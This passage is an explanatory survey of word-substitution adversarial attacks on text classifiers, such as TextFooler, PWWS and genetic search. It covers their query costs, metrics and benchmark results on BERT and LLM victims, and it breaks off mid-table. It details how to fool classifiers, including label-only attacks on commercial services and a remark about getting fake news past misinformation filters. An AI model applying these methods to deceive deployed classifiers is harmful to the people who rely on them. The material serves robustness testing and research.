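# Word-substitution attacks and robustness benchmarks for text classifiers

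## What a word-substitution test measures

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Companies and researchers use classifiers to decide whether a review is favourable (sentiment analysis), sort news articles by topic, flag likely misinformation and find posts that break a platform's rules. Nearly all classifiers today are neural networks trained on labelled examples. Their mistakes can be costly. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, mention investors who trade on the sentiment that a model extracts from reviews. Anyone who can make the model give a wrong answer could lead those investors into bad trades.

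Researchers usually evaluate a classifier by measuring its accuracy on texts it was not trained on. This measures how well it classifies ordinary text, but not text edited to fool it. A word-substitution attack produces such edited text by replacing a few words with near-synonyms until the classifier's output changes.

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a short example. A sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. An attack called TextFooler changed "Perfect" to "Spotless". A person would still read the sentence as praise, but the classifier labelled it negative with 100% confidence.

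The second sentence is an adversarial example, meaning an altered text that the classifier gets wrong although it classified the original correctly and the right label has not changed. The classifier under test is called the victim model. Both conditions are necessary. If the victim model had already misclassified the original, the attack would not have caused the error. If the new word were "Poor", the right label would have changed to "negative", so predicting "negative" would not be an error.

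### Why text has no invisible changes

The idea comes from image recognition. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the values in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. No viewer could notice the change, but the image network GoogLeNet then labeled the panda a gibbon. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the famous picture.

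Their explanation uses a model that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker shifts every input by a tiny amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the total changes by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. Even a small photograph has more than 100,000 inputs, so the total can change a lot although no single value changes by more than ε.

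Text does not allow such small changes. A twenty-word sentence has only twenty places to change, and each change replaces a whole word where the reader can see it. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) also point out that most attacks on images follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input hurts the model most, and there is no gradient with respect to a word itself. An attack can use word vectors instead, which are lists of numbers that place related words near each other, but replacing every word with a near neighbour produces sentences that look odd to readers.

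Attacks that alter individual characters can change a model's input without visibly changing the text. The documentation of TextAttack, a software library for running attacks on text classifiers, lists a 2021 recipe that inserts invisible characters and swaps letters for look-alikes, so the model receives different character codes. Replacing whole words visibly changes the text, so word-substitution attacks have to use a weaker condition, that people would still give the text the same label and accept it as normal language. An altered text that meets this condition is valid, and much of the disagreement about word-substitution tests is over how to check it.

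### Four demands on an altered text

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) split that condition into four requirements and illustrate each with a spoiled version of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

- The meaning must stay the same. "A winter's day" fails.
- The change must add no grammar errors. "Shall I compares thee" fails.
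- The two texts must overlap heavily, character by character. A version with "5umm3r's" and a mangled "compare" fails, though a patient reader could decode it.
- The text must not arouse suspicion. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the sense and the grammar, but "gonna" only entered the written record in 1806, and a reader may well conclude that someone has tampered with the line.

The importance of each demand depends on the case. Someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar. Someone uploading a pirated document does not need to avoid suspicion, because the people who download it know it has been altered and do not mind. The first demand, that the meaning stay the same, is a proxy for the tester's actual requirement that the correct label stay the same. Keeping the meaning usually keeps the label, but if a classifier separates Modern from Early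 Modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning and changes the correct label. Synonym attacks are meant to meet all four demands. Attacks that misspell words drop the demand for grammar, and attacks that paraphrase whole sentences drop the demand for overlap with the original.

### The parts of an attack

In *TextAttack*, Morris and colleagues describe every attack as a combination of four parts.

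The goal defines success, which for a classifier is normally any wrong label (an untargeted attack) and less often one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). The candidate source, or transformation, proposes replacement words. It may be a dictionary such as WordNet, a set of counter-fitted vectors (word vectors adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart), or a masked language model such as BERT, which predicts which words fit a position in a text. Filters, or constraints, then reject some of the proposals. A filter may require the new word to be the same part of speech as the old one, cap the number of changes, or compare the original and altered texts with a sentence encoder, a model that turns a whole text into a vector. The search method calls the victim model to determine which words to try, in what order, and when to stop. Each call is a query.

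A fixed combination of the four is an attack recipe, normally named after the paper that introduced it. The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues appeared in 2018. PWWS and TextFooler followed in 2019, then BAE, BERT-Attack and a recipe that uses particle swarm optimisation in 2020. From 2021 a series of attacks worked without access to the victim model's probabilities. The first recipes to use a large language model (LLM) appeared in October and November 2023. The October paper, *An LLM can Fool Itself* (2023), prompts an LLM to alter the sentence by changing characters, words or the whole phrasing. In November, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced LLM-Attack in *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models*. They asked an LLM only for a list of synonyms and changed little else in the attack.

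| Recipe | Candidates from | Main filters | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack (2018) | counter-fitted vectors | word-vector distance, language-model score, share of words changed | genetic algorithm |
| PWWS (2019) | WordNet | none beyond stop words | greedy, important words first |
| TextFooler (2019) | counter-fitted vectors | word-vector distance, part of speech, sentence encoder | greedy, important words first |
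| BERT-Attack (2020) | masked language model | sentence encoder, number of words changed | greedy, important words first |
| Particle swarm (2020) | HowNet, a dictionary of word meanings | none beyond stop words | particle swarm |
| LLM-Attack (2023) | prompted LLM | word-vector distance, part of speech, sentence encoder, no names or pronouns | greedy, important words first |

Every recipe in the table also leaves stop words such as "the" unchanged. The recipes differ in several columns at once, so a tester cannot tell from the table alone which difference made one recipe beat another.

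### What the attacker can see

Attacks also differ in how much access to the victim model they need. An attacker with gradient access has the model itself and can calculate how its output would respond to a change in each word's vector. HotFlip, from 2017, works this way. PWWS, TextFooler and BERT-Attack use score access, which means the attacker submits texts and gets back the label probabilities. Scores make the search much easier because the attacker can see that a substitution has lowered the probability of the right label from 99% to 80%, even though the predicted label hasn't changed.

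With label-only access, the attacker learns nothing from a substitution unless the label flips. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual workaround, which is to replace words at random until the label flips, then improve the altered text step by step, for instance by putting original words back, while checking that the label stays wrong. Another option, used in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025), is to rank the candidates by the probabilities of a surrogate, a second model that stands in for the one under attack.

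Label-only access is the realistic case for an outsider. According to Guo and colleagues, most commercial services return no probabilities. These services also charge for queries and may notice thousands of nearly identical ones. A developer testing their own classifier can give the attack any information it uses. Score access is a sensible default for these tests because the developer wants to find weaknesses whether or not a particular outsider could find them.

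### Datasets and victim models

Most papers report results on the same few English text datasets. The sizes below come from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced TextFooler.

| Dataset | Task | Training texts | Test texts | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | film reviews, one sentence, positive or negative | 9,000 | 1,000 | 20 |
| IMDB | film reviews, full length, positive or negative | 25,000 | 25,000 | 215 |
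| Yelp | reviews of businesses, positive or negative | 560,000 | 38,000 | 152 |
| AG News | news items: world, sports, business, science and technology | 120,000 | 7,600 | 43 |

Text length affects the results. One replaced word is 5% of an average MR review but under 0.5% of an average IMDB review, so an attack on an IMDB review has many more words to try replacing, and the reported percentage of changed words can still be small. Because each text takes many queries, testers usually attack a sample, typically of 500 or 1,000 texts, rather than the whole test set.

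The three standard victim models are WordCNN, WordLSTM and BERT. WordCNN is a convolutional network that detects short runs of words that help identify the class. WordLSTM is a recurrent network that processes the text word by word and keeps a memory of earlier words. The version of BERT that Jin and colleagues used has 110 million parameters and was trained on large amounts of general text before any training on the task. Before any attack, WordCNN scored 79.9% on the MR test set, WordLSTM 82.2% and BERT 85.8%.

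These models are old and small by now, and researchers keep using them mainly to compare new results with earlier ones. Guo and colleagues still attacked all three in July 2026, on all four datasets, and added LLaMA 2, Vicuna and a GPT-4o model. *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) did much the same with a smaller relative of BERT and the LLM Qwen2.5.

### The metrics

After-attack accuracy is the victim model's accuracy once every successful alteration has replaced its original. Attack success rate is the share of originally correct texts for which the attack finds an altered text that the victim model gets wrong. Papers report one or the other, and it is easy to convert between them:

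success rate = (original accuracy − after-attack accuracy) / original accuracy

Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy on MR from 86.0% to 11.5%. Out of 1,000 reviews, BERT classified 860 correctly before the attack and 115 after it, so the attack succeeded on 745 of the 860, a success rate of (86.0 − 11.5)/86.0 = 86.6%. This differs from the drop in accuracy, which is 74.5 percentage points, and from BERT's error rate after the attack, which is 88.5% because it also counts the 140 reviews that BERT misclassified before the attack.

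Attack success rate lets readers compare how vulnerable models are to attack, even when their original accuracy differs. After-attack accuracy is more useful for choosing a model to deploy because it counts the mistakes a classifier made before the attack as well as those the attack caused.

Neither figure measures how much the attack damaged the text. The perturbation rate is the share of a text's words that were replaced. Chen and colleagues average it over successful attacks only, while Singh and colleagues define the average over the whole test set. Semantic similarity is the cosine between the sentence-encoder vectors of the original and altered texts, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. Papers usually measure fluency by the number of new grammar errors and by perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the text a low probability. The number of queries per text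 measures the attack's efficiency. Some papers also show the altered texts to people and report how often they still choose the original label, which is the only one of these measures that directly tests whether that label still applies.

A comparison by Guo and colleagues shows why success rate alone is not enough to rank attacks. They allowed each attack only 50 queries per MR review, with BERT as the victim model. TextFooler, which uses the model's output probabilities, succeeded on 13.7% of the reviews. The label-only attacks succeeded on 90.7%, since replacing words at random flips the label quickly. However, one of these, a genetic attack called HLA, replaced 31% of the words on average, with a similarity of 0.72. TextFooler replaced 11% in its few successful attacks, with a similarity of 0.88. Which of the two attacks is stronger depends on whether the original labels are still correct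 for HLA's texts.

Chen and colleagues therefore write the task as a set of conditions that must hold together. For an original text X with label y, a victim model f and an altered text X′:

f(X′) ≠ y, Pert(X, X′) ≤ ρ, Sim(X, X′) ≥ τ, queries ≤ B

The tester chooses a limit ρ on the perturbation rate, a limit τ on the similarity and a query budget B. Any success rate holds only for the limits used in that test.

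### Why the attack cannot try everything

All the altered texts that the candidates and filters together allow make up the search space. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, give its size before filtering. Suppose a text has W words and each has T candidates. Each word then has T + 1 options, to stay or to give way to one of the candidates. The options multiply across the words, and one combination is the original itself, which leaves

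(T + 1)^W − 1

altered texts. For an MR review of 20 words with 10 candidates each, that is 11^20 − 1, or about 7 × 10^20. At a thousand queries a second the job would take some 21 billion years. In practice many words have no acceptable substitute, and filters remove a good part of the rest, but ten replaceable words with five candidates each still give about 60 million texts, for a single short review.

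So every practical recipe uses a heuristic search, which examines only a tiny part of the space. A greedy search that ranks the words first needs a number of queries roughly proportional to W × T, but it can miss adversarial examples.

### What success and failure prove

Greedy search misses many adversarial examples. Yoo and colleagues ran several search methods against the same BERT model on Yelp reviews, with the same WordNet candidates and the same filters. The greedy method that ranks words the way TextFooler does succeeded on 54.3% of the texts, using an average of 238 queries per text. Particle swarm optimisation succeeded on 74.9%, using an average of 28,971 queries. So for at least a fifth of the reviews, an adversarial example existed but the greedy search missed it, and a tester who used only that search would have counted the model as robust on those reviews.

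Establishing robustness requires showing that no combination of allowed synonyms changes the model's answer. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) sets this as the aim of its defence. There are too many combinations to run, so this requires a mathematical proof about the model. Certified accuracy is the share of texts that the model classifies correctly and for which such a proof succeeds. For a given search space, the model's true worst-case accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its after-attack accuracy, and a better attack or a better proof narrows the gap.

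Both figures, though, depend on the assumption that every text in the search space has kept its label. In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed the description of a film from "riveting" to "baffling". A classifier that then answers "negative" is arguably right, but the test counts it as fooled. When Morris and colleagues tightened the filters until human judges agreed, on average, that the meaning was preserved, TextFooler's success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

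## TextFooler step by step

TextFooler starts from a text that the victim model classifies correctly and replaces one word at a time until the predicted label changes or no words are left to try. Jin and colleagues designed it for an attacker who can see the model's output scores.

The attack first ranks the words by how much the prediction depends on them. It then goes down the ranking and looks for a replacement for each word. For example, suppose a classifier with two labels, positive and negative, correctly calls the film review "A dull plot and a tired script" negative with probability 0.96. All the probabilities for this review are invented.

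### Ranking the words

To measure how much a word matters, TextFooler deletes it and submits the rest of the text. Let F_Y(X) be the probability that the model gives the correct label Y for the text X, and let X∖w be the text without the word w. If the shortened text keeps its label, the importance score is the fall in that probability:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

Deleting "dull" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.96 to 0.70, so "dull" scores 0.26. Deleting "tired" lowers it to 0.81, a score of 0.15. The other five words have lower scores.

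If the deletion changes the label to a wrong one, Ȳ, the formula also counts what the wrong label has gained:

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Ȳ(X∖w) − F_Ȳ(X)]

Suppose deleting a word from another review lowers "negative" from 0.96 to 0.40 and raises "positive" from 0.04 to 0.60. The word's score is 0.56 + 0.56 = 1.12.

With only two labels, the extra term never changes the ranking. The two probabilities add up to 1, so a deletion that flips the label always causes a bigger fall than one that doesn't, and the extra term only doubles that fall. With more labels, it can change the ranking. For example, a model might label a news item "world" at 0.90, with "business" at 0.04 (again invented). Deleting one word lowers "world" to 0.40 and spreads the rest evenly over the three other topics, so the label stays the same and the word scores 0.50. Deleting another word lowers "world" only to 0.42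 but raises "business" to 0.50, which changes the label. This word scores 0.48 + 0.46 = 0.94, so TextFooler tries it first, even though deleting it lowers the right label's probability slightly less.

TextFooler then removes stop words from the ranking, mainly to keep the grammar intact. The list in the original code, which TextAttack copies, also protects the meaning to some extent, because it includes "not", "no", "never" and "nothing", so the attack cannot succeed by replacing these negations. The list also includes "empty", so TextFooler cannot replace that word even when a review uses it to criticize a film. In the example, this step removes both uses of "a" and the "and", which leaves "dull", "tired", "plot" and "script".

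The attack's success depends heavily on the word ranking. Jin and colleagues reran the attack on BERT with the words in random order, holding the share of changed words constant. Accuracy on the MR film reviews fell only to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% for the ranked attack. On AG News it fell to 80.8% instead of 12.5%. TextFooler scores each word's importance by deleting it, while other attacks mask the word or use gradients. It calculates these scores only once, on the original text, so they don't reflect how one replacement may change the importance of the remaining words.

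### Finding and filtering candidates

For the top-ranked word, TextFooler searches a set of counter-fitted vectors and collects up to 50 nearest neighbours whose cosine similarity to the original word is above 0.7. Jin and colleagues chose both numbers by experiment. Allowing more neighbours or lowering the similarity threshold would give the attack more words to try, but more of them would change the meaning.

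TextFooler then filters the candidates with two checks. The part-of-speech check keeps only candidates with the same part of speech as the original word, so an adjective can only replace an adjective. The sentence-similarity check puts the candidate into the text and encodes the text before and after the swap with the Universal Sentence Encoder (2018). TextFooler keeps the candidate if the similarity between the two vectors is above a threshold, ε.

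In the published algorithm, the second filter compares the text after each swap with the version just before it, which already contains any earlier replacements. After the sixth replacement, for example, the text only has to be close to one in which five words have already changed. The text can therefore drift away from the original even if every replacement passes the filter.

The filter still removes some very bad candidates. In a review that compares a film to "a south of the border melrose place", the attack replaced "place" with "spot" when it used the sentence check and with "mise" when it didn't. In another review, which called computer-animated faces "very expressive", "expressive" became "affective" with the check and "diction" without it. "Affective" is also wrong, but it is an adjective, unlike "diction". Dropping the check made the attack stronger, lowering BERT's accuracy on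 MR to 6.2% instead of 11.5%, but it also reduced the average similarity between original and altered reviews from 0.65 to 0.58.

### Choosing the replacement

Each candidate that passes the filters goes to the victim model, at a cost of one query. What TextFooler does next depends on the answers:

- If any candidates change the label, it takes the one that leaves the text most similar to the original, and stops.
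- If none does, it keeps the candidate that lowers the probability of the correct label most, and moves on to the next word in the ranking. If no candidate lowers the probability at all, the original word stays.

If the ranking runs out before the label changes, the attack has failed on that text.

Suppose three candidates for "dull" and two for "tired" get through the filters. The invented probabilities are:

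| Text submitted | Probability of "negative" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A boring plot and a tired script | 0.95 | rejected |
| A bland plot and a tired script | 0.74 | rejected |
| A dim plot and a tired script | 0.61 | lowest, so "dim" stays in |
| A dim plot and a weary script | 0.43 | label flips, closer to the original: final text |
| A dim plot and an exhausted script | 0.38 | label flips, less similar |

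None of the candidates for "dull" flips the label, so TextFooler keeps "dim" as the replacement and moves on to "tired". Both "weary" and "exhausted" push the probability of "negative" below one half, which changes the label to positive. "Exhausted" lowers the probability further, but TextFooler selects "weary" because it chooses among candidates that flip the label by similarity alone.

The attack used 13 queries: one for the original text, seven for the deletions, three for "dull" and two for "tired". It changed two of the seven words, a perturbation rate of 29%. The version in TextAttack would need ten queries because it skips the three stop words before it starts deleting.

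"A dim plot and a weary script" doesn't mean quite the same thing as the original. A dull plot is boring, whereas a dim one sounds stupid or hard to make out. A tired script recycles worn-out ideas, and "weary" loses that sense. Most readers would probably still take the review as negative, so the label is still correct.

The shift has two causes. First, counter-fitted vectors give each word a single vector regardless of context, so the neighbours of "dull" include words for poor light as well as words for boredom. Second, TextFooler uses similarity to choose between candidates only at the last replacement. Before that, it always takes the most damaging word that the filters allow. It therefore chose "dim" over "bland", which passed the same filters and fits a plot better but did less damage to the prediction. TextFooler also never revisits an earlier replacement, so it does not try "a bland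 plot and a weary script", which might also have fooled the model.

Jin and colleagues found the same kind of error in their own output. In "One man shows the ransom money to the other", the attack replaced "shows" with "testify", which is a neighbour of "show" in a different sense. They also found grammatical errors, such as "A man with headphones is motorcycle", where the original had "biking". The last type of error depends on the task. They tested TextFooler on textual entailment as well as classification, and in entailment the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. "A kid is running" follows from a sentence about a running kid in a red hat, but "A girl is running" does not. Replacing "kid" with "girl" therefore changes the correct answer, though the same swap might be harmless in a film review.

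### The version most people run

Many later papers run TextFooler through TextAttack rather than the original code. The library's recipe differs from the paper's description, and the differences matter when comparing published results.

The minimum similarity between the original word and its replacement is 0.5, although the paper gives 0.7. According to a comment in TextAttack, the released TextFooler code used 0.5. The part-of-speech check lets nouns and verbs replace each other, which allows errors like "motorcycle". The sentence encoder compares only a window of 15 words and skips any text shorter than that, so it would not check the seven-word review above or many MR reviews.

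The sentence threshold has a stranger history. The code measures similarity by the angle between two sentence vectors, which should be

similarity = 1 − angle/π

On this scale, a threshold of 0.5 would accept any angle up to 90 degrees, which excludes almost nothing. But the original code left out the division by π, so its threshold of 0.5 allowed angles only up to 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. TextAttack uses the correct formula and reproduces the original behaviour by setting the threshold to 1 − 0.5/π, or about 0.84. A new implementation of TextFooler that used the correct formula with a threshold of 0.5 would be a much more permissive attack.

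### Results on BERT

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test texts from each of five classification datasets. Four are the MR, IMDB, Yelp and AG News sets described earlier. The fifth, Fake News, comes from a competition on the data-science site Kaggle to classify news articles as real or fake, and its articles average 885 words. The table shows the results for BERT, with success rates calculated from the two accuracies.

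| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success rate | Words changed | Similarity | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 86.6% | 16.7% | 0.65 | 166 |
| IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85.0% | 6.1% | 0.86 | 1,134 |
| Yelp | 97.0% | 6.6% | 93.2% | 13.9% | 0.74 | 827 |
| AG News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 86.7% | 22.0% | 0.57 | 357 |
| Fake News | 97.8% | 19.3% | 80.3% | 11.7% | 0.76 | 4,403 |

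These results on 2019 models were surprising mainly because BERT was new and looked robust. The older networks did even worse. On IMDB, TextFooler reduced accuracy to 0.0% for WordCNN and 0.3% for WordLSTM, and it changed fewer words than it did for BERT.

The attack succeeded about equally often on MR and AG News, but it altered the AG News texts much more. It changed about three words in an average MR review, compared with nine or ten of the 43 words in an average news item, where similarity to the original dropped to 0.57. The AG News successes are therefore the least trustworthy. The percentage of words changed can also mislead for long texts, since 11.7% of an average Fake News article is about a hundred words.

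Fake News also has the highest accuracy after the attack, for all three victim models. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a model classify a real article as fake, but much harder to do the reverse. The average does not show this difference. For someone running a misinformation filter, the figure that matters is the one for fake articles, since someone writing fake news would be trying to get it classified as real.

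TextFooler made between five and eight queries per word of text. On Fake News, it used about a fifth of its queries to test the effect of deleting words, before replacing any.

TextFooler outperformed earlier attacks. Against WordLSTM on IMDB, it succeeded on 99.7% of texts and changed 5.1% of the words. The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues, which used different filters, succeeded on 97.0% of texts and changed 14.7% of the words.

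The altered texts are fairly specific to the model they were made for. When Jin and colleagues gave the IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT to the other two networks, WordCNN still classified 84.1% correctly and WordLSTM 85.1%. Testing a classifier's robustness therefore requires running the attack on that classifier, because adversarial examples made for another model will make it look more robust than it is.

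### What the human judges found

Jin and colleagues also checked whether people read the altered texts the same way as the originals. They used 100 MR reviews altered to fool WordLSTM and 100 sentence pairs from SNLI, an entailment dataset, altered to fool BERT. Two university-educated native English speakers did each task after passing a trial batch.

The judges first rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, the grammar of a shuffled mix of original and altered texts. They then labelled a shuffled mix of both without being told the model's predictions. Finally, they compared each altered text with its original and rated the pair similar (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0).

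| | MR (WordLSTM) | SNLI (BERT) |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, original texts | 4.22 | 4.50 |
| Grammar, altered texts | 4.01 | 4.27 |
| Same label for original and altered text | 92% | 85% |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.91 | 0.86 |

This is a good result for MR. If the correct label had changed in the remaining 8% of texts, no longer counting them as successful attacks would raise WordLSTM's accuracy after the attack from 3.1% to about 9%, and the model would still fail on most reviews. Some of the 8% may also be ordinary disagreement, since people do not always agree about unaltered reviews.

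The evidence is thin, though. With 100 texts, the 92% has a margin of error of about five points. It also comes from attacks on WordLSTM, not BERT. Attacking BERT required changing more words and resulted in slightly lower similarity. Nobody rated the AG News texts, where the attack did the most damage. The judges in the 2020 re-evaluation by Morris and colleagues were also harsher.

### Why it is still a standard baseline

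TextFooler has lasted partly because it is easy to run. A single TextAttack command attacks a ready-made BERT classifier for MR, as Morris and colleagues show in their instructions. The recipe works on any classifier that returns probabilities, and it takes a few hundred queries for a short text. Researchers can also compare new results with years of published ones.

Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (*destroR*, 2025) call TextFooler and BAE "standard baselines" and use both to attack classifiers for Bangla, a language for which few attacks exist. They first trained five models on adversarial examples to harden them. TextFooler still succeeded on 32.1% of the texts, averaged over models and datasets. BAE, which takes its candidates from a masked language model, succeeded on 54.2%. The researchers used an automatic similarity score and no human judges, so some of those successes may be texts whose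 correct label changed.

Researchers also use TextFooler to test systems other than text classifiers. *RTD-Guard* (2026) introduces a detector for adversarial texts and tests it on the output of four attacks, including TextFooler and a stricter version of it. *ZeroGAR* (2026) tests models that classify the nodes of a network, such as linked documents, partly from the text attached to each node. Most of its text attacks use an LLM to rewrite the text. Because a reader might notice this, the benchmark adds four attacks that swap single words, with TextFooler as the main one.

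A test from October 2026 in *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how strong the recipe is now. It ran TextFooler on Jev, a model that picks an answer from a list of options supplied with each request. On SST-2, a set of short film reviews, TextFooler changed 30.6% of the answers that Jev had got right. The researchers then had two LLMs label the altered reviews without seeing the correct answer, and counted a success only if both gave the original label, which lowered the rate to 12.2%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the same check cut the success rate from 83.8% to 6.9%. The check may be too strict there, because it also rejects an altered question when an LLM doesn't know the answer.

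Charmer, an attack that edits individual characters, succeeded on 94.9% of the same film reviews before the check and 59.2% after it. It averaged 5,756 queries per text over four datasets, compared with 329 for TextFooler. A model that withstands TextFooler has therefore passed a well-known test that uses relatively few queries, and a more thorough attack may still break it.

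## Choosing which words to change

TextFooler ranks the words of a text once, by deleting each in turn, and then works down the list. Other attacks score the words differently, and some compare whole altered texts instead of ranking words. The method strongly affects how many queries an attack makes and how many words it changes, but usually has less effect on how often the attack succeeds.

### Scoring one word at a time

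Instead of deleting a word, an attack can put a placeholder where it stood, either the token that the model uses for words outside its vocabulary or, with BERT, the mask token. The fall in the probability of the correct label y is the word's saliency:

S_i = P(y | x) − P(y | x with a placeholder for word i)

This takes one query per word, as deletion does. Yoo and colleagues found the two about equally effective in their benchmark of search methods.

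Neither score takes the available synonyms into account. A model may depend heavily on a word that has no damaging replacement, and the attack then wastes its first queries there. PWWS, short for probability weighted word saliency, corrects for this. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, first try every synonym of every word in the otherwise unchanged text. Let ΔP_i be the largest fall in probability that any synonym of word i causes. The word's score is then

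H_i = φ_i × ΔP_i, where φ_i = e^(S_i) / (e^(S_1) + … + e^(S_W))

The second formula, a softmax, turns the saliencies of the W words into positive weights that add up to 1.

A classifier assigns the earlier invented review, "A dull plot and a tired script", a 0.96 probability of being negative. Suppose "dull" has a saliency of 0.26, "tired" 0.15 and the other five words zero. The weights of the two adjectives are then 0.174 and 0.156. If the best synonym for "dull" lowers the probability by 0.35 and the best one for "tired" lowers it by 0.41, their scores are 0.061 and 0.064. PWWS therefore replaces "tired" first, whereas a ranking by saliency alone would start with "dull".

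Saliency has little effect in this formula. "Dull" has nearly twice the saliency of "tired" but only 12% more weight, because the softmax shrinks the relative differences between small numbers. In a long review, where most single words change the probability by a few hundredths at most, the weights are almost equal, so PWWS in effect ranks words by how much their best synonym changes the probability.

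Ren and colleagues compared PWWS with simpler attacks that used the same WordNet synonyms. The table gives the accuracy of two networks on IMDB reviews after each attack, with the share of words replaced in brackets.

| Attack | WordCNN | Two-way LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 84.9% |
| Random synonyms | 45.4% (22.0%) | 37.8% (17.8%) |
| Best synonyms, in reading order | 10.0% (15.1%) | 3.6% (4.3%) |
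| Best synonyms, by saliency | 9.6% (14.4%) | 3.9% (4.7%) |
| PWWS | 5.5% (3.8%) | 2.0% (3.4%) |

Most of the drop in accuracy came from choosing the best synonym for each word. With those synonyms, replacing words in order of saliency was no better than replacing them from left to right. The PWWS order lowered accuracy a little further, and on WordCNN it cut the number of replaced words by almost three quarters.

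### Gradients, explanations and random order

A tester who has the model itself can rank all the words at once. Training minimizes a number called the loss, and the gradient of the loss with respect to a word's vector measures how strongly the loss reacts to small changes in that vector. The length (norm) of this gradient is the word's importance score. One forward and one backward run of the model give the scores for the whole text, however long it is. The scores are only approximate, because replacing a word with a synonym makes a large jump in vector space and the gradient describes tiny steps. In 12 of the 15 settings that Yoo and colleagues tested, deletion and placeholder scores did at least as well as gradients.

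Explanation tools can also score words. LIME, a widely used one, makes many variants of a text, for instance by leaving out random words, and collects the classifier's prediction for each. It then fits a simple model to these predictions, giving more weight to variants close to the original, and uses that model to score each word's contribution. Each variant requires a query, and a reliable fit needs more variants than the text has words, so LIME takes more queries than deletion.

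Chiramal and Soh (2025), in *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI*, avoid that load on the victim by trying their altered texts on surrogate models first. Their evidence is a handful of sentences. They made 12 versions of "possibility of bankruptcy. lack of assurance. Poor stability." by replacing one word in each with a synonym, such as "short" for "Poor". Eleven fooled a BERT model, four fooled a model called Funnel, one fooled RoBERTa and none fooled DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. A surrogate is therefore a poor guide unless it resembles the victim. *LimeAttack* (2023) uses the same family of explanation methods in label-only attacks.

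An attack can also take the words in random order, which requires no ranking and is a useful baseline. A large language model can propose an order without querying the victim model.

| Ranking | Access needed to rank | Queries to rank W words with T candidates each |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion or placeholder | scores | W |
| PWWS | scores | W + W × T |
| Gradient norm | gradients | one pass forwards and one backwards |
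| LIME | scores | one per variant, usually well above W |
| Random | none | 0 |

### Searches that compare whole texts

An attack that ranks the words first fixes the order of its changes before making any. Plain greedy search instead tries all candidates at all positions at every step, keeps the single most damaging change, and repeats the search on the new text. It can therefore adjust when one replacement makes another word more important.

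Beam search keeps several texts at each step instead of one. With a width of 8, it scores every possible single change, keeps the eight most damaging texts, tries every further change to each of them, and again keeps the eight most damaging. This helps when the most damaging first change doesn't lead to a successful attack. TextFooler never tried "a bland plot and a weary script" because it had already chosen "dim". A beam wide enough to keep "bland" as well would have tried it.

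The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues works on a population of 60 altered texts at a time, using steps modeled on natural selection.

1. *Starting population.* The attack makes 60 copies of the original and changes one word in each. It picks the word at random, favouring words with many synonyms, and takes up to eight neighbours from counter-fitted vectors. A language model narrows them to the four that fit the surrounding words best, and the attack inserts the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label.
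2. *Selection.* The fitness of each text is the probability that the victim model gives to the wrong label. If the fittest text already gets that label, the attack stops. Otherwise this text passes unchanged into the next generation, and the attack draws pairs of parents, with fitter texts more likely to become parents.
3. *Crossover.* Each pair produces a child text, which takes every word at random from one parent or the other. A child can thus combine useful changes that arose separately.
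4. *Mutation.* The attack changes one more word in each child, in the same way as in the first step, and goes back to selection. It gives up after 20 generations.

Alzantot and colleagues tested this attack on 1,000 IMDB reviews that an LSTM network had classified correctly. They cut the reviews to 100 words and let the attack change at most 20% of the words. It succeeded on 97% of the reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. In one review, "terrible acting, terrible plot" became "horrific acting, horrific plot", "kids" became "youngsters", and the model's prediction switched from negative to positive. Repeatedly applying the word-changing step to a single text, without a population, succeeded on only 52% and changed 19% of the words. On SNLI, where the attack could change only one sentence of about nine words, the population-based attack succeeded on 70%.

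Twenty volunteers then labelled 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. This is good evidence that the changes usually preserved the label. The evidence that the genetic algorithm works well is weaker, because it beat only a crude baseline.

Particle swarm optimisation also works on a population, usually of 60 texts over 20 rounds. In each round, the attack makes one new substitution in every text, chosen from all possible single changes. It then mixes each text with the best version of that text so far and the best version found across the whole population. This moves the population towards promising combinations without settling on one too early, but scoring every possible change to every text takes a lot of computation.

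Yoo and colleagues give how the number of queries grows for each search method. Here b is the beam width, p is the population size and g is the number of rounds. The last two columns use ten candidates per word, b = 8, p = 60 and g = 20.

| Search | Queries grow with | 20 words | 150 words |
|---|---|---|---|
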